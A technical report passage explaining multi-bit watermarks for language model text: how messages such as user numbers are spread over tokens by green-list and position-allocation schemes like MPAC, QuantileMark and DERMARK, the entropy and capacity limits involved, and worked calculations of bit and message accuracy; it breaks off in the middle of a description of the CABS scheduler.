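# Multi-bit watermarks in language model text: spreading a message over tokens and recovering every message equally well

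## What it means to hide a message in generated text

A multi-bit watermark is a message, such as a user number, hidden in the word choices of text from a language model. The company that runs the model uses a secret key to bias those choices. Readers see ordinary prose, but someone with the key can use a program to recover the message. Simpler watermarks show only whether a particular model wrote the text. Companies already use watermarks commercially, as Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues note in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), and practical uses increasingly require multi-bit watermarks.

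A watermark that carries a message can work better for some messages than for others, a problem that a yes-or-no watermark does not have. Two customers could send the same prompt, and one could get slightly worse text, or text that is harder to trace, only because of their user number. *QuantileMark* (Zhu, Huang and Wan, 2026) uses the term "message symmetry" for the goal that the choice of message should affect neither the quality of the text nor the outcome of verification. Whether a watermark achieves this depends on how it interferes with the model's sampling.

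### How a model picks the next token

A language model generates text one token per step, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model takes the prompt and everything written so far and computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. The softmax function turns the logits l into probabilities, p(k) = exp(l_k) / Σ exp(l_i). These probabilities, before any watermark changes them, are the base distribution, p0. The program draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text and begins the next step.

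We can picture the draw as a line from 0 to 1 on which each token occupies a stretch as long as its probability. The program picks a uniformly random number u and outputs the token whose stretch contains u. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, four candidates have probabilities 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. With these probabilities, u = 0.37 gives the first token and u = 0.93 gives the third. A watermark can change the lengths of the stretches or how the program picks u.

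The room for hiding a message depends on the entropy of the distribution, H = −Σ p log2 p, which measures the uncertainty of the choice in bits. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2 bits, the four candidates above have about 1 bit, and a choice with only one possible token has 0 bits. At a low-entropy step, the model puts most of its probability on one or a few tokens. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, give the example of "Barack", which "Obama" follows almost every time. Forcing another word there damages the text, but keeping "Obama" adds no evidence of a watermark, since a human would have written the same thing. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a production model, likewise explains that a nearly deterministic choice doesn't help detection because the watermark has nothing to shift.

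### Random choices that a detector can repeat

The detector has to work out which tokens the watermark favoured at each step from the finished text alone. Pseudorandom numbers make this possible. A pseudorandom generator turns a starting number, the seed, into a stream of numbers that look random, and the same seed always gives the same stream. At each step the watermark computes its seed, called the context hash, from the secret key and the last few tokens. *ArcMark* (Gilani, Vithana and colleagues, 2026), for instance, joins the key to the text of the three preceding tokens and hashes the result with SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function. The preceding tokens are in the text, so anyone with the key can repeat the calculation.

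If the seed came from the key alone, the watermark would favour the same tokens at every step, and a simple word count might expose it. Using one preceding token as well is better, but an attacker could still discover the rule. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that mapping the whole rule by brute force requires submitting about |V|^(1+h) tokens to the detector, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary and h is the number of preceding tokens in the hash. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 2.5 billion for h = 1 and 125 trillion for h = 2. A longer window also makes the watermark easier to damage by editing, because changing a single token alters the next h context hashes as well. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest h = 2 or 3 for this simple kind of hash.

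### The green list

The best-known yes-or-no watermark, also from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, adds very little to ordinary sampling. At each step the program does the following:

1. It computes the context hash and seeds the generator with it.
2. It uses the generator to pick a random share γ of the vocabulary, the green list. All other tokens are red.
3. It adds a constant bias δ to the logit of every green token.
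4. It applies softmax and samples as usual.

Adding δ to a logit multiplies that token's weight by e^δ, about 7.4 when δ = 2. If green tokens hold half of the base distribution at some step, their share rises to 88%. If a single red token holds 99% and green tokens hold the rest, the green share rises only from 1% to about 7%, so the model still writes the red token about 93% of the time. The bias therefore mainly affects steps where several tokens are likely.

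To check a text of T tokens, the detector rebuilds the green list at every step and counts the green tokens, g. Someone who wrote without knowing the lists would hit green about γT times by luck, with a standard deviation of √(γ(1 − γ)T). The score measures how many standard deviations the count lies above that:

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

With T = 200 and γ = 0.5, unwatermarked text has 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 7.07. Using δ = 2 and the small model OPT-1.3B, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found an average of 159.5 green tokens in watermarked text, so z = 59.5 / 7.07 = 8.4. They set the threshold at z = 4, which takes 129 green tokens. At that threshold, the detector should in theory report a watermark in about 3 of every 100,000 unwatermarked texts, which is its false positive rate. It caught 98.4% of the watermarked texts. Most of those it missed had low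 entropy, typically because the model was repeating memorised text or filling in a template. According to *BiMark* (2025), which presents a later multi-bit method, the z-test generally controls false positives, while the entropy of the model's output influences the misses.

The formula assumes that each token is an independent coin toss, which isn't true of repeated text. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the name thirty times has thirty green tokens from a single toss. Counting each repeated sequence only once corrects for this.

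### One message out of many

A green list only shows that text is watermarked. To encode a message such as a user number, the watermark must change the token probabilities in a way that depends on the message. This takes two programs, an encoder and a decoder. At each step, the encoder takes the base distribution, the key, the recent tokens and the message, and produces the altered distribution from which the model samples. The decoder takes the finished text and the key, and produces its best guess at the message. Both programs must use all the same settings, including how they split text into tokens.

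Most designs split the message into symbols, because giving every possible message its own set of green lists would require the decoder to compute a score for each one. A 24-bit message has 16,777,216 possible values, and each additional bit doubles the work. A symbol of m bits takes one of M = 2^m values, and its place in the message, numbered from 1 to H, is called its message position. Zhu and colleagues encode 24 bits as 12 symbols with four possible values each.

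*Advancing Beyond Identification* (Yoo, Ahn and Kwak, 2023) extends the green list to carry a message. Its method, MPAC, splits the vocabulary into several lists at each step instead of two. A keyed rule, called position allocation, chooses which message position the step encodes, and MPAC adds the bias δ to tokens in the list that matches the symbol at that position. For each message position, the decoder finds the list whose tokens appeared most often. The green list is the special case with one message position and a fixed symbol.

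Dividing the tokens among the symbols of a message leaves little evidence for each symbol. If a 300-token text carries 12 symbols, each gets about 25 tokens, whereas a yes-or-no detector can use all 300 to decide whether the text is watermarked. Some of each symbol's tokens will also come from low-entropy steps, which give the decoder almost no information. The decoder outputs a message for any text, even one a human wrote, so it needs a separate test for whether a message is present.

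### Who holds the key, and what the detector needs

In the use that Yoo and colleagues describe, a user sends a prompt, and the provider returns text that carries data about the request, such as a user ID, a timestamp or a location. The user publishes the text, perhaps after editing it. If the text turns out to be harmful, the detector checks for a watermark and decodes the message, which lets the provider trace the account without storing everyone's queries. Other designers would also embed the model version.

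In this arrangement the provider holds the key. Someone who knows the key can see which tokens carry the signal and replace them, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest running a secret-key detector behind an interface and watching for people who submit many variants of one text. Zhu and colleagues go further and argue that the provider should run multi-bit detection itself, because an outsider can't interpret a user number without the provider's customer database. This argument is good for user numbers but weaker for a timestamp or a model version, which any trusted party with the key and the code table could read.

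Text-only detection, used by the green list and MPAC, needs just the text and the key. White-box detection also runs the model over the finished text to recompute the base distribution at each step. The detector can then give less weight to tokens where the model had little choice. A plain count gives "Obama" after "Barack" the same weight as an adjective the model could have replaced with ten others.

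Zhu and colleagues built QuantileMark for white-box detection and compared it with MPAC on long answers to questions, with 24 bits in 300 tokens. QuantileMark recovered 95.0% of the bits and MPAC recovered 87.7%. The two methods also embed the message differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from access to the model. Detection took about 0.35 seconds per text with QuantileMark and 0.11 with MPAC. That difference is trivial for a provider investigating one complaint, but Gloaguen and colleagues want to check text at the scale of the internet, and they argue that a detector for that purpose should not need the model.

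White-box detection also requires the provider to keep every old model in working order for as long as it wants to read messages in that model's text. If the message is the model version, the provider must already know the version to choose the right model for detection, or else try each candidate in turn.

### Bit accuracy and message accuracy

Researchers measure recovery in two ways. Bit accuracy is the share of bits that the decoder gets right, which is 50% for random guessing. Message accuracy is the share of texts for which the decoder gets every bit right. Gilani and colleagues argue that message accuracy is the measure that matters in practice, because one wrong bit changes the message and may attribute the text to the wrong person.

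A watermark with high bit accuracy can still get most messages wrong. For our own calculation, take a message of 12 four-valued symbols and a bit accuracy of 95%, the figure for QuantileMark above. Assume a wrongly decoded symbol is equally likely to be any of the three other values. Two of them differ from the true value in one bit and the third differs in both, so a wrong symbol has 4/3 wrong bits on average, out of two. A bit error rate of 5% therefore means a symbol error rate of 5% × 3/2 = 7.5%. If symbol errors are independent, the chance that all 12 symbols are right is 0.925^12, or about 39%. To get 99% of messages right under the same assumptions, a watermark would need a bit accuracy of about 99.94%.

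In practice, bit errors are not independent. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking*, measured bit accuracy and message accuracy for MPAC on texts of up to 256 tokens from Llama3-8B. The last column is this report's own calculation of what message accuracy would be if every bit failed independently.

| Message length | Bit accuracy | Message accuracy | If bit errors were independent |
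|---|---|---|---|
| 24 bits | 95.5% | 44.5% | 33% |
| 32 bits | 93.9% | 25.5% | 13% |
| 48 bits | 89.1% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

In every row, the measured message accuracy is higher than it would be if bit errors were independent, as one would expect if errors cluster in difficult texts and leave other texts error-free. An error-correcting code may explain part of the difference, because Wang and colleagues used one in their message-accuracy tests but did not specify for which methods. Entropy also matters, since MPAC's message accuracy at 24 bits fell from 44.5% to 19.0% on Gemma2-9B, which generates lower-entropy text.

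Both measures are averages, so they can hide the unfairness that message symmetry is meant to exclude. A system with a message accuracy of 39% might recover every user number 39% of the time, or it might recover half of the numbers 60% of the time and the other half 18% of the time.

### The order of the decisions

A designer must first choose the message length and symbol size, which determine how much evidence the text must contain. The designer then chooses how to spread the message over the text. *HiMark* (2026) sorts common methods by this second choice: some build the whole message into the rule at every step, some divide the text into segments that generally carry one bit each, and some use position allocation.

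The designer then decides how a symbol value affects the draw, either by giving each value a share of the base distribution or by transforming the random number u. The designer can now check on paper whether the messages average out to the base distribution, which Zhu and colleagues call message-unbiasedness, and consider what that average does not guarantee for any single message. The next step is to design the decoder and the test for presence, which are both needed to measure whether every message is recovered equally often. Resistance to edits comes last, but it can force the designer to start over, because deleting a word disturbs the context hashes that all the other choices depend on.

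## Choosing the message length and the size of a symbol

The message length depends on how many different things the message must be able to express. A field with N possible values needs log2 N bits, rounded up, so doubling the number of values adds only one bit.

### Counting the bits

Suppose a provider expects up to 10 million accounts and wants the message in each text to identify which account requested it and on which day. To detect when the decoder misreads the message, the provider also adds check bits, which it computes from the other bits by a fixed rule.

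| Field | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| User number | 10,000,000 | 24 |
| Day, over ten years | about 3,650 | 12 |
| Check bits | – | 8 |
| Total | | 44 |

If the decoder outputs a wrong message, 8 check bits will match it by chance about once in 256 times. With 16 check bits, that falls to once in 65,536. The check bits take up room in the text like any others, and the decoder can misread them too. Recording the time to the hour instead of the day would take 5 more bits.

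Embedding the username itself would waste bits. Yoo and colleagues estimate that a five-character username needs at least 35 bits, at about 7 bits per character. They consider numbering users instead, but object that this is inflexible when users come and go. The objection seems weak if the provider never reuses a number and keeps some spare. In our example, 24 bits provide 16.8 million numbers for 10 million accounts, and a 25th bit would double the supply.

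A 300-token answer is about 225 words long. Embedding 44 bits in it requires about 0.15 bits per token. A four-valued symbol carries two bits, so the message has 22 positions, and each gets about 14 tokens.

### Entropy as the upper limit

For QuantileMark, Zhu and colleagues prove that a token with base probability p reveals at most −log2 p bits about the symbol, however many values the symbol can take. A token with a probability of 50% reveals at most 1 bit, one at 80% at most about 0.32 bits, and one at 99% at most about 0.01 bits. On average, −log2 p equals the entropy of the step.

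*Distributional Information Embedding* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proved a similar limit for multi-bit watermarks in general. Let K be the number of possible messages and T the number of tokens, so that the rate is (log2 K)/T bits per token. If the chance of a decoding error is to shrink to zero as texts get longer, the rate cannot exceed the entropy per token. A decoder that is almost always right must get almost log2 K bits about the message from the text and the key's random numbers together. The proof assumes that the random numbers alone carry no information about the message, so all of it must come from the text, which cannot carry more information than its entropy.

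The basic result assumes that every token is an independent draw from the same distribution, which isn't true of any language model. He et al. extend it to stationary ergodic text, in which the statistics stay the same throughout and can be learned from one long sample. The limit is then the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next token given everything before it. Real answers are not stationary either, since they may switch from prose to a list or a quotation. A watermark that distorts the text can exceed the original model's entropy by making the text more random, but this lowers the text's quality.

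We can estimate how far away this limit is from perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. Its base-2 logarithm is the average surprise in bits per token, which is at least as large as the entropy. Zhu and colleagues report a perplexity of 2.65 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's unwatermarked answers to questions. By our calculation, that implies an entropy of at most about 1.4 bits per token, or 420 bits in 300 tokens. The 44 bits in our example are about a tenth of that.

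For text-only detection, however, the limit is lower. Gilani and colleagues derive the Shannon capacity, which is the highest rate at which the error probability can still be made as small as one likes. They require the watermark to be distortion-free: for every message, averaging over the shared random numbers must give back the model's own distribution. They also assume that each step's next-token distribution is itself a random draw, independent of those at other steps. The encoder sees this distribution only when it reaches the step, and the decoder never sees it. Under these assumptions,

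capacity = max I(W; X)

where X is the token, W is a signal that combines the message with the shared random numbers, and I(W; X) is the number of bits that the token reveals about the signal. The maximum is over all ways of choosing W and turning it into a token that meet the distortion-free requirement.

Gilani and colleagues work this out for a simple model in which two randomly chosen tokens have a probability of 1/2 each at every step, so the entropy is exactly 1 bit per token. If the vocabulary has only three tokens, numbered 1 to 3, the encoder can signal 0 by picking the lower-numbered token of the pair and 1 by picking the higher. Token 1 always means 0, and token 3 always means 1. Token 2 carries no information, because it could be the higher of 1 and 2 or the lower of 2 and 3. It comes up a third of the time, so the capacity is 2/3 of a bit per token. In a large vocabulary almost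 every token is ambiguous to some degree, and the capacity falls to about 0.279 bits per token.

A white-box detector could recompute the pair at each step and read the full bit. In this simple model, a detector that doesn't know the alternatives loses 72% of the capacity. The remaining 28% is enough for about 84 bits in 300 tokens, but real text has many steps with hardly any choice. Gilani and colleagues call working out the capacity for more realistic distributions a challenge for future work.

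### What a low false positive rate costs

The detector must also avoid finding messages in text that a human wrote, which uses up entropy too. In their 2025 paper, He and colleagues construct an ideal distortion-free watermark for very long texts. If α is the highest false positive rate that the provider will accept, their construction works when

(log2 K + log2(1/α)) / T ≤ entropy per token.

A false positive rate of one in a million therefore takes as much entropy as 20 message bits. In our example, the provider needs enough entropy for 64 bits instead of 44.

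Two papers from 2026 deal with texts of limited length, where some error may be unavoidable. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes*, calculate the smallest error that any watermark can achieve under a false positive limit. Here an error means either missing the watermark or decoding the wrong message. For a watermark without distortion the minimum is

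Σ max(P(x) − α/K, 0)

where the sum runs over all possible texts x, and P(x) is the probability that the model writes x.

The term α/K arises because a human might write any given text x. The detector may report a message in x for at most a share α of the possible random numbers, and that share must be split among the K messages. An even split gives each message α/K. If the model writes x with a higher probability than α/K, the detector cannot recover the message from the excess.

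To give an example of our own, suppose the model can write 2^40 equally likely texts and α is 2^−20, or about one in a million. With a 20-bit message, α/K is 2^−40, which equals the probability of each text, so the error can be zero. Each additional message bit halves the best possible success rate, to 50% at 21 bits and about 6% at 24 bits. Low entropy also raises the error. If the model gives one particular answer 30% of the time, almost all of that 30% counts as error, however the watermark is designed.

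He and colleagues also show that the lowest possible average error equals the lowest possible error for the message that is hardest to recover, so in principle a designer doesn't have to make some user numbers harder to read to improve the average. The result assumes that neither the text alone nor the random numbers alone reveal anything about the message. It applies to the best possible watermark, so a particular design can satisfy this assumption and still recover some messages more often than others.

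Huang, Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints*, found a mistake in the construction that He and colleagues proposed for short texts in 2025. The lower bound was correct, but the construction didn't reach it because its decoder was too restrictive. In 2026, He and colleagues reached the bound with a decoder that makes some of its decisions at random, and came close with an ordinary one. Huang and colleagues reached it exactly with an ordinary decoder, provided there are no more messages than tokens in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 50,000, this limits messages to 15 bits.

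These constructions are useful as proofs rather than as designs. Huang and colleagues give two, and we calculate from their formula that even the one with fewer keys needs about 10^75 of them for only 16 messages and a 50,000-token vocabulary.

### How many values a symbol should have

After fixing the message length, the designer can divide the message into many small symbols or a few large ones. The options for a 24-bit message in 300 tokens are as follows.

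| Bits per symbol | Values per symbol | Message positions | Tokens per position | Wrong values to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 12.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 25 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 37.5 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 50 | 15 |

Larger symbols give the decoder more tokens for each decision, but each decision is harder because it is among more possible values. Encoding is also harder because, in MPAC, more values mean shorter vocabulary lists, and a shorter list is less likely to contain a token that fits the sentence.

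In the original 2023 tests of MPAC, Yoo and colleagues compared several options by generating news-like texts of 250 tokens with LLaMA-2-7B and a bias of δ = 2, then measuring bit accuracy.

| Vocabulary lists | 8 bits | 16 bits | 24 bits | 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, each with half the vocabulary | 97.8% | 92.2% | 87.5% | 84.9% |
| Two, each with a quarter | 96.6% | 90.5% | 85.8% | 82.0% |
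| Four, each with a quarter | 98.6% | 95.1% | 90.0% | 87.1% |

Four lists did best at every length, and the advantage was statistically significant except at 8 bits. Eight lists brought no significant gain over four. Yoo and colleagues explain this by the trade-off above, in which the extra tokens per position help but the extra possible answers hurt.

Our own simple calculation gives a similar pattern. If every list holds an equal share of the base distribution and δ = 2, the correct list receives 88% of the tokens with two lists, 71% with four and 51% with eight. One token then reveals 0.47 bits of information about the symbol with two lists, 0.68 with four and 0.63 with eight. Real distributions are much less even, but it makes sense that most of the benefit comes from going from two lists to four. Zhu and colleagues also found that two or three bits per symbol worked best for QuantileMark,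 which does not use vocabulary lists.

More values per symbol can also make it harder to tell whether a text has a watermark at all. MPAC's detector counts the tokens in the fullest list at each message position. In unwatermarked text, chance alone pushes the fullest of eight lists further above its expected share than the fullest of two. Yoo and colleagues accordingly observed that more lists improved the reading of messages but made detection worse.

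### Longer messages in 300 tokens

Zhu and colleagues tested QuantileMark with messages of 24 to 56 bits in 300-token answers to questions, using four-valued symbols throughout. They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unwatermarked one. We calculated the message accuracy in the last column ourselves, assuming that symbol errors are independent.

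| Message length | Tokens per symbol | Bit accuracy | AUC | Message accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 bits | 25 | 95.0% | 0.9997 | 39% |
| 32 bits | 18.8 | 92.0% | 0.9997 | 13% |
| 40 bits | 15 | 90.3% | 0.9997 | 4% |
| 48 bits | 12.5 | 88.0% | 0.9994 | 0.9% |
| 56 bits | 10.7 | 86.9% | 0.9995 | 0.2% |

Detection, which can use all 300 tokens, stayed almost perfect while the messages became harder to read. The loss of bit accuracy, which Zhu and colleagues describe as graceful, is severe for a provider that needs the whole user number. This is true even if clustered errors make the true message accuracy somewhat higher than the values in the last column.

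A detector can also have a high AUC but miss many watermarked texts at very low false positive rates. MPAC reached an AUC above 0.99 with 32-bit messages after 200 tokens. But when Yoo and colleagues allowed only one false positive in 100,000 texts, the share of watermarked texts that MPAC detected fell from 95.1% with 8-bit messages to 79.3% with 32-bit messages. QuantileMark may do better, but we can't tell from its AUC alone.

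For the provider in our example, 300 tokens are probably too few. If bit errors are independent and the decoder outputs only its best guess for each bit, the standard formula for the amount of information that gets through is n(1 − h(e)), where n is the message length, e is the bit error rate and h(e) = −e log2 e − (1 − e) log2(1 − e). We calculate from the table that this is about 17 bits for the 24-bit messages and 25 bits for the 56-bit ones. The user number and the day need 36 bits, so they would not fit even with an ideal error-correcting code. The provider could drop the day, which would still leave very little margin, or embed the message only in longer answers.

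If the information grew in proportion to the text, the 36 bits would need at least 440 tokens. MPAC's results suggest that this estimate is optimistic. Yoo and colleagues lengthened the message and the text together, so that each message position always had about 31 tokens. Bit accuracy fell from 95.1% for 16 bits in 250 tokens to 91.3% for 32 bits in 500 and 84.6% for 64 bits in 1,000, whereas proportional growth would have kept it constant. A designer therefore needs to test the watermark on texts as long as those it will be used on.

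## Assigning each token to one part of the message

With 22 symbols to embed in a 300-token answer, the provider in our example needs a rule for which symbol each token carries. The decoder must be able to apply the same rule to the finished text, even if someone has edited it, and every symbol should get enough tokens. It is hard to achieve both. A rule that treats each step separately works well on edited text but divides the tokens unevenly among the symbols. Keeping count makes the division even, but if someone deletes a word, the decoder miscounts from that point on.

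### The draw in MPAC

MPAC, the method of Yoo and colleagues, makes a fresh random draw at every step. The encoder does the following:

1. It computes the context hash from the last h tokens and seeds the generator with it.
2. It draws a message position between 1 and H.
3. It looks up the symbol at that position.
4. It shuffles the vocabulary with the same seed and cuts it into M lists of equal size, ignoring any tokens left over.
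5. It adds the bias δ to the list whose number matches the symbol and samples as usual.

The 8-bit message 01100011, for example, splits into the four symbols 1, 2, 0 and 3. If the draw gives position 4, where the symbol is 3, the encoder favours list 3. At the next step the last few tokens are different, which gives a new position and new lists.

The decoder starts with an empty table that has a row for each message position and a column for each symbol value. For each token, it recomputes the context hash, repeats the draw and the shuffle, finds the list that contains the token, and adds one vote to the matching cell. At the end, it takes the value with the most votes in each row. It can do this without knowing the message because the draw depends only on the key and the text.

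This makes decoding fast. For a 24-bit message of four-valued symbols, the table has only 48 cells. *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that MPAC's decoder took about 0.01 seconds per text for every message length from 12 to 32 bits. Its estimates for two methods that try every message were 8,300 and 29,000 seconds at 32 bits.

Because the positions are independent, part of a message can also survive when the rest is damaged. Yoo and colleagues contrast this with methods that feed the whole message into the hash. In those methods, the lists for 0000 are as unrelated to those for 0001 as to those for 1111, so the decoder tends to recover either the whole message or a random one. In MPAC, damage to the votes for one symbol leaves the other symbols readable. If a provider can read 11 of the 12 symbols in a user number, at most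 four accounts match those symbols.

The votes also show which symbols are doubtful. Yoo and colleagues measure confidence in a symbol by how surprising its winning count would be if all lists were equally likely. The decoder can then output several candidate messages that differ only where confidence is low. If the messages identify accounts, a few candidates may be enough to start an investigation, but they are weak grounds for banning anyone.

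### Positions with too few tokens

Random draws don't give every position the same number of tokens. If T tokens fall independently on H positions, each position gets T/H on average, with a standard deviation of √(T(1/H)(1 − 1/H)). We calculated the following table for 300 tokens.

| Message positions | Average tokens per position | Standard deviation | Chance that some position gets three tokens or fewer |
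|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25 | 4.8 | below 0.001% |
| 22 | 13.6 | 3.6 | about 1% |
| 32 | 9.4 | 3.0 | about 40% |

More positions make the message harder to recover, because each position gets fewer tokens on average and the counts vary more relative to that average. The standard deviation is 19% of the average with 12 positions and 32% with 32.

To see how a shortage affects the symbol, we calculated how often the vote gives the wrong value when the symbol has four possible values, δ = 2, and the decoder breaks ties at random. In the middle column, each list holds a quarter of the base distribution at every step, so the correct list gets 71% of the tokens. In the last column, each token has a 50% chance of coming from a step where only one token is possible, and that token falls in a random list.

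| Tokens at the position | Symbol error rate with free choice at every step | Symbol error rate with no choice at half the steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 29% | 52% |
| 3 | 16% | 44% |
| 5 | 8% | 36% |
| 9 | 2% | 24% |

When every step allows a free choice of token, nearly all the risk of error comes from positions that receive very few tokens. When half the steps offer no choice, even a position with an equal share of nine tokens is decoded wrongly about a quarter of the time. A 32-symbol message in such text would have almost no chance of being recovered in full, even if the tokens were divided equally among the positions.

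Real text can spread tokens over positions less evenly than independent draws would, because some tokens are very common. Qu and colleagues point out that if the context hash uses only the preceding token, every token that follows "the" goes to the same position. "The" makes up 3.4% of the tokens in C4, a large collection of web text, which is more than the 3.1% that each of 32 positions would get in an even split. We calculate that in 300 tokens, about 10 would follow "the" and the rest of the vocabulary would send about 9 more to the same position. That position would then get about twice its even share, leaving fewer tokens for the others.

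Qu and colleagues illustrate the problem by spreading 200 tokens over 16 one-bit positions, which receive between 3 and 23 tokens each. The standard deviation of these counts is 6.0, compared with 3.4 if each token's position were drawn independently. They also found that the bits MPAC got wrong often had few tokens or none. A longer context helps because a particular run of four tokens recurs far less often than a single word.

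Uneven allocation makes two messages easier to confuse if they differ only at a position that receives few tokens. With a fixed key and a one-token context, this will tend to be the same position from one text to the next. Uneven allocation does not by itself favour one user number over another, because all messages share the same positions.

Ties can introduce a bias, however. In many software libraries, the function that finds the largest value returns the first one when several are equal. A decoder that relies on such a function would read every empty position as 0, so it would recover user numbers with many zeros more often than others. Breaking ties at random, or marking the symbol as unreadable, avoids this.

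### Fewer positions and a balanced vocabulary

The simplest remedy is to use fewer, larger symbols. In the illustration above, packing the 16 bits into four symbols of four bits gives token counts of 48, 56, 48 and 48. MPAC can't do this easily, because a four-bit symbol would require 16 short vocabulary lists.

Qu and colleagues avoid this restriction by making the symbol's value part of the seed. At each step, the encoder hashes the key, the preceding token and the value together, and uses the hash to select half the vocabulary as a green list. The decoder tries each possible value and chooses the one whose green lists contain the most tokens from the text. With five-bit symbols, it must rebuild 32 green lists for every token. Decoding is therefore slower than with MPAC, but a 32-bit message still takes only 0.6 seconds.

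They also replace the random draw with a table that assigns every token in the vocabulary to a message position. At each step, the encoder looks up the preceding token's position in this table. To build the table, the program shuffles the vocabulary with the secret key and cuts the shuffled list into consecutive groups, one for each position. It makes the groups' total frequencies in ordinary text nearly equal by choosing the cuts that minimise the sum of the squared totals.

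The program finds the best cuts by dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones. Let D(i, j) be the lowest sum of squares for dividing the tokens up to number i into j groups. If the last group starts at token ℓ, the tokens before it must already form j − 1 groups in the best way, so

D(i, j) = min over ℓ of [D(ℓ − 1, j − 1) + (frequency of tokens ℓ to i)²].

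The groups have to be consecutive because finding the best division into arbitrary groups is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Even with consecutive groups, the work grows with the square of the vocabulary size. We estimate about 15 billion elementary steps for 50,000 tokens and six groups, but the provider has to do this only once for each key and message format.

The more lasting drawback is that the position depends on a single preceding token. A similar table for pairs of tokens would need 2.5 billion entries for a 50,000-token vocabulary. The single-token table also relies on average frequencies, so an answer that keeps repeating the same technical terms will still overload the positions those terms map to.

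Qu and colleagues recovered the whole message in 97.6% of 200-token texts at 20 bits and 94.0% at 32 bits, compared with 49.2% and 8.4% for MPAC. The comparison doesn't show how much balancing contributed, because their method also uses larger symbols, a different kind of green list and an error-correcting code. At 20 bits, adding check symbols to go from six positions to eight lowered message accuracy from 97.6% to 95.6%, even though the longer code could correct two wrong symbols instead of one. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to greater imbalance, but each position also had fewer tokens on average.

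Qu and colleagues used a strong bias of δ = 6, and there is conflicting evidence on how this affects the text. They found only a slight rise in perplexity, and 25 human raters saw no loss of quality. But *MirrorMark* (Jiang, Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues, 2026), which calls the method RSBH, reports a perplexity of 32.8 for 54-bit messages in 300 tokens, compared with 7.3 for unwatermarked text. Qu and colleagues always took the highest-scoring token after adding the bias, while Jiang and colleagues sampled from the top 100.

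### Segments that grow until they hold one bit

Positions with the same number of tokens can have different amounts of evidence. One position may get 25 tokens from free-flowing prose and another 25 from a quotation the model has memorised. *DERMARK* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the random draw with consecutive segments of text, each carrying one bit. A segment continues until it probably contains enough evidence for its bit.

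Within a segment, the encoder favours the green half of the vocabulary for a 1 and the red half for a 0. The decoder reads the bit from the colour that appears more often. After each token, the encoder estimates the probability p_t that the step produces the intended colour. It closes the segment after N tokens if

(Σ p_t − N/2) / √(Σ p_t(1 − p_t)) ≥ z.

The numerator is the expected lead over an even split, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the count. The provider chooses z based on how reliable each bit should be, with z = 1.28 for 90%. To estimate p_t, the encoder averages over both possible bits, weighted by the colours so far in the segment, so a decoder can repeat the calculation without being given the bit.

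We calculated the segment length needed for 90% reliability at δ = 2 in two extreme cases. If each colour holds half of the base distribution at every step, p_t is 0.88 and two tokens are enough. If one colour holds 99% of the base distribution at every step and is equally likely to be green or red, p_t is only about 0.53 and about 350 tokens are needed. A fixed length between these two values would be longer than necessary in the first case and too short for 90% reliability in the second.

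Lin and colleagues compared DERMARK with Balance-Marking, a method that uses segments of fixed length. At equal detection rates, DERMARK needed about two fewer tokens per bit on the small model OPT-1.3B and one fewer on GPT-2. On the quarter of the texts where Balance-Marking did worst, DERMARK needed at least four fewer tokens per bit. This larger difference may overstate DERMARK's advantage, since some of those texts were probably in the worst quarter by chance.

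Decoding is harder in DERMARK than in MPAC. The decoder must recompute the model's probabilities, so it can't work from the text alone, and it must also find where each segment ends. If it applied the closing rule from start to finish, a small edit could move a boundary and every boundary after it. It therefore searches for the set of boundaries that best fits both the rule and the colour imbalance expected in each segment. The computation grows with the square of the text length, and the decoder repeats the search until its settings stop changing.

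If tokens remain after the last bit, the encoder fills them with the opposite of that bit so that the decoder can tell where the message stops. If the answer ends too early, the last bits are missing, whereas with position allocation a short answer weakens all the symbols a little. Qu and colleagues similarly object to consecutive segments in general because deleting one sentence can remove all the evidence for a bit.

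### Keeping count within frames

Another way to balance the positions is to count the tokens assigned to each and always give the next token to the position with the fewest. In an unedited text, 300 tokens over 12 positions would then give exactly 25 each.

A single inserted word breaks this scheme. The decoder counts the extra token, so its tally no longer matches the encoder's. It then finds a different set of least-used positions and assigns the next token to the wrong position. This changes the tally again, and most votes in the rest of the text count toward the wrong positions. In MPAC, the same insertion affects only the new token and the next h tokens, because each draw depends only on the last h tokens.

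Jiang and colleagues contain the damage by resetting the count at places that the text itself determines. Their scheduler, CABS, divides the text into short frames. At each step, it does the following:

1. It skips the step if the last h tokens have already appeared as a context, because the same random numbers would come up again.
2. It finds the positions with the fewest tokens in the current frame.
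3. It picks one of them at random, using the key and the last h tokens as the seed.
4. It adds one to the count for that position.
5. It hashes a window of the last W tokens. If the last f bits of the hash are all zero and the frame has reached its minimum length, it ends the frame and sets all counts to zero. It also ends any frame that reaches the maximum length.

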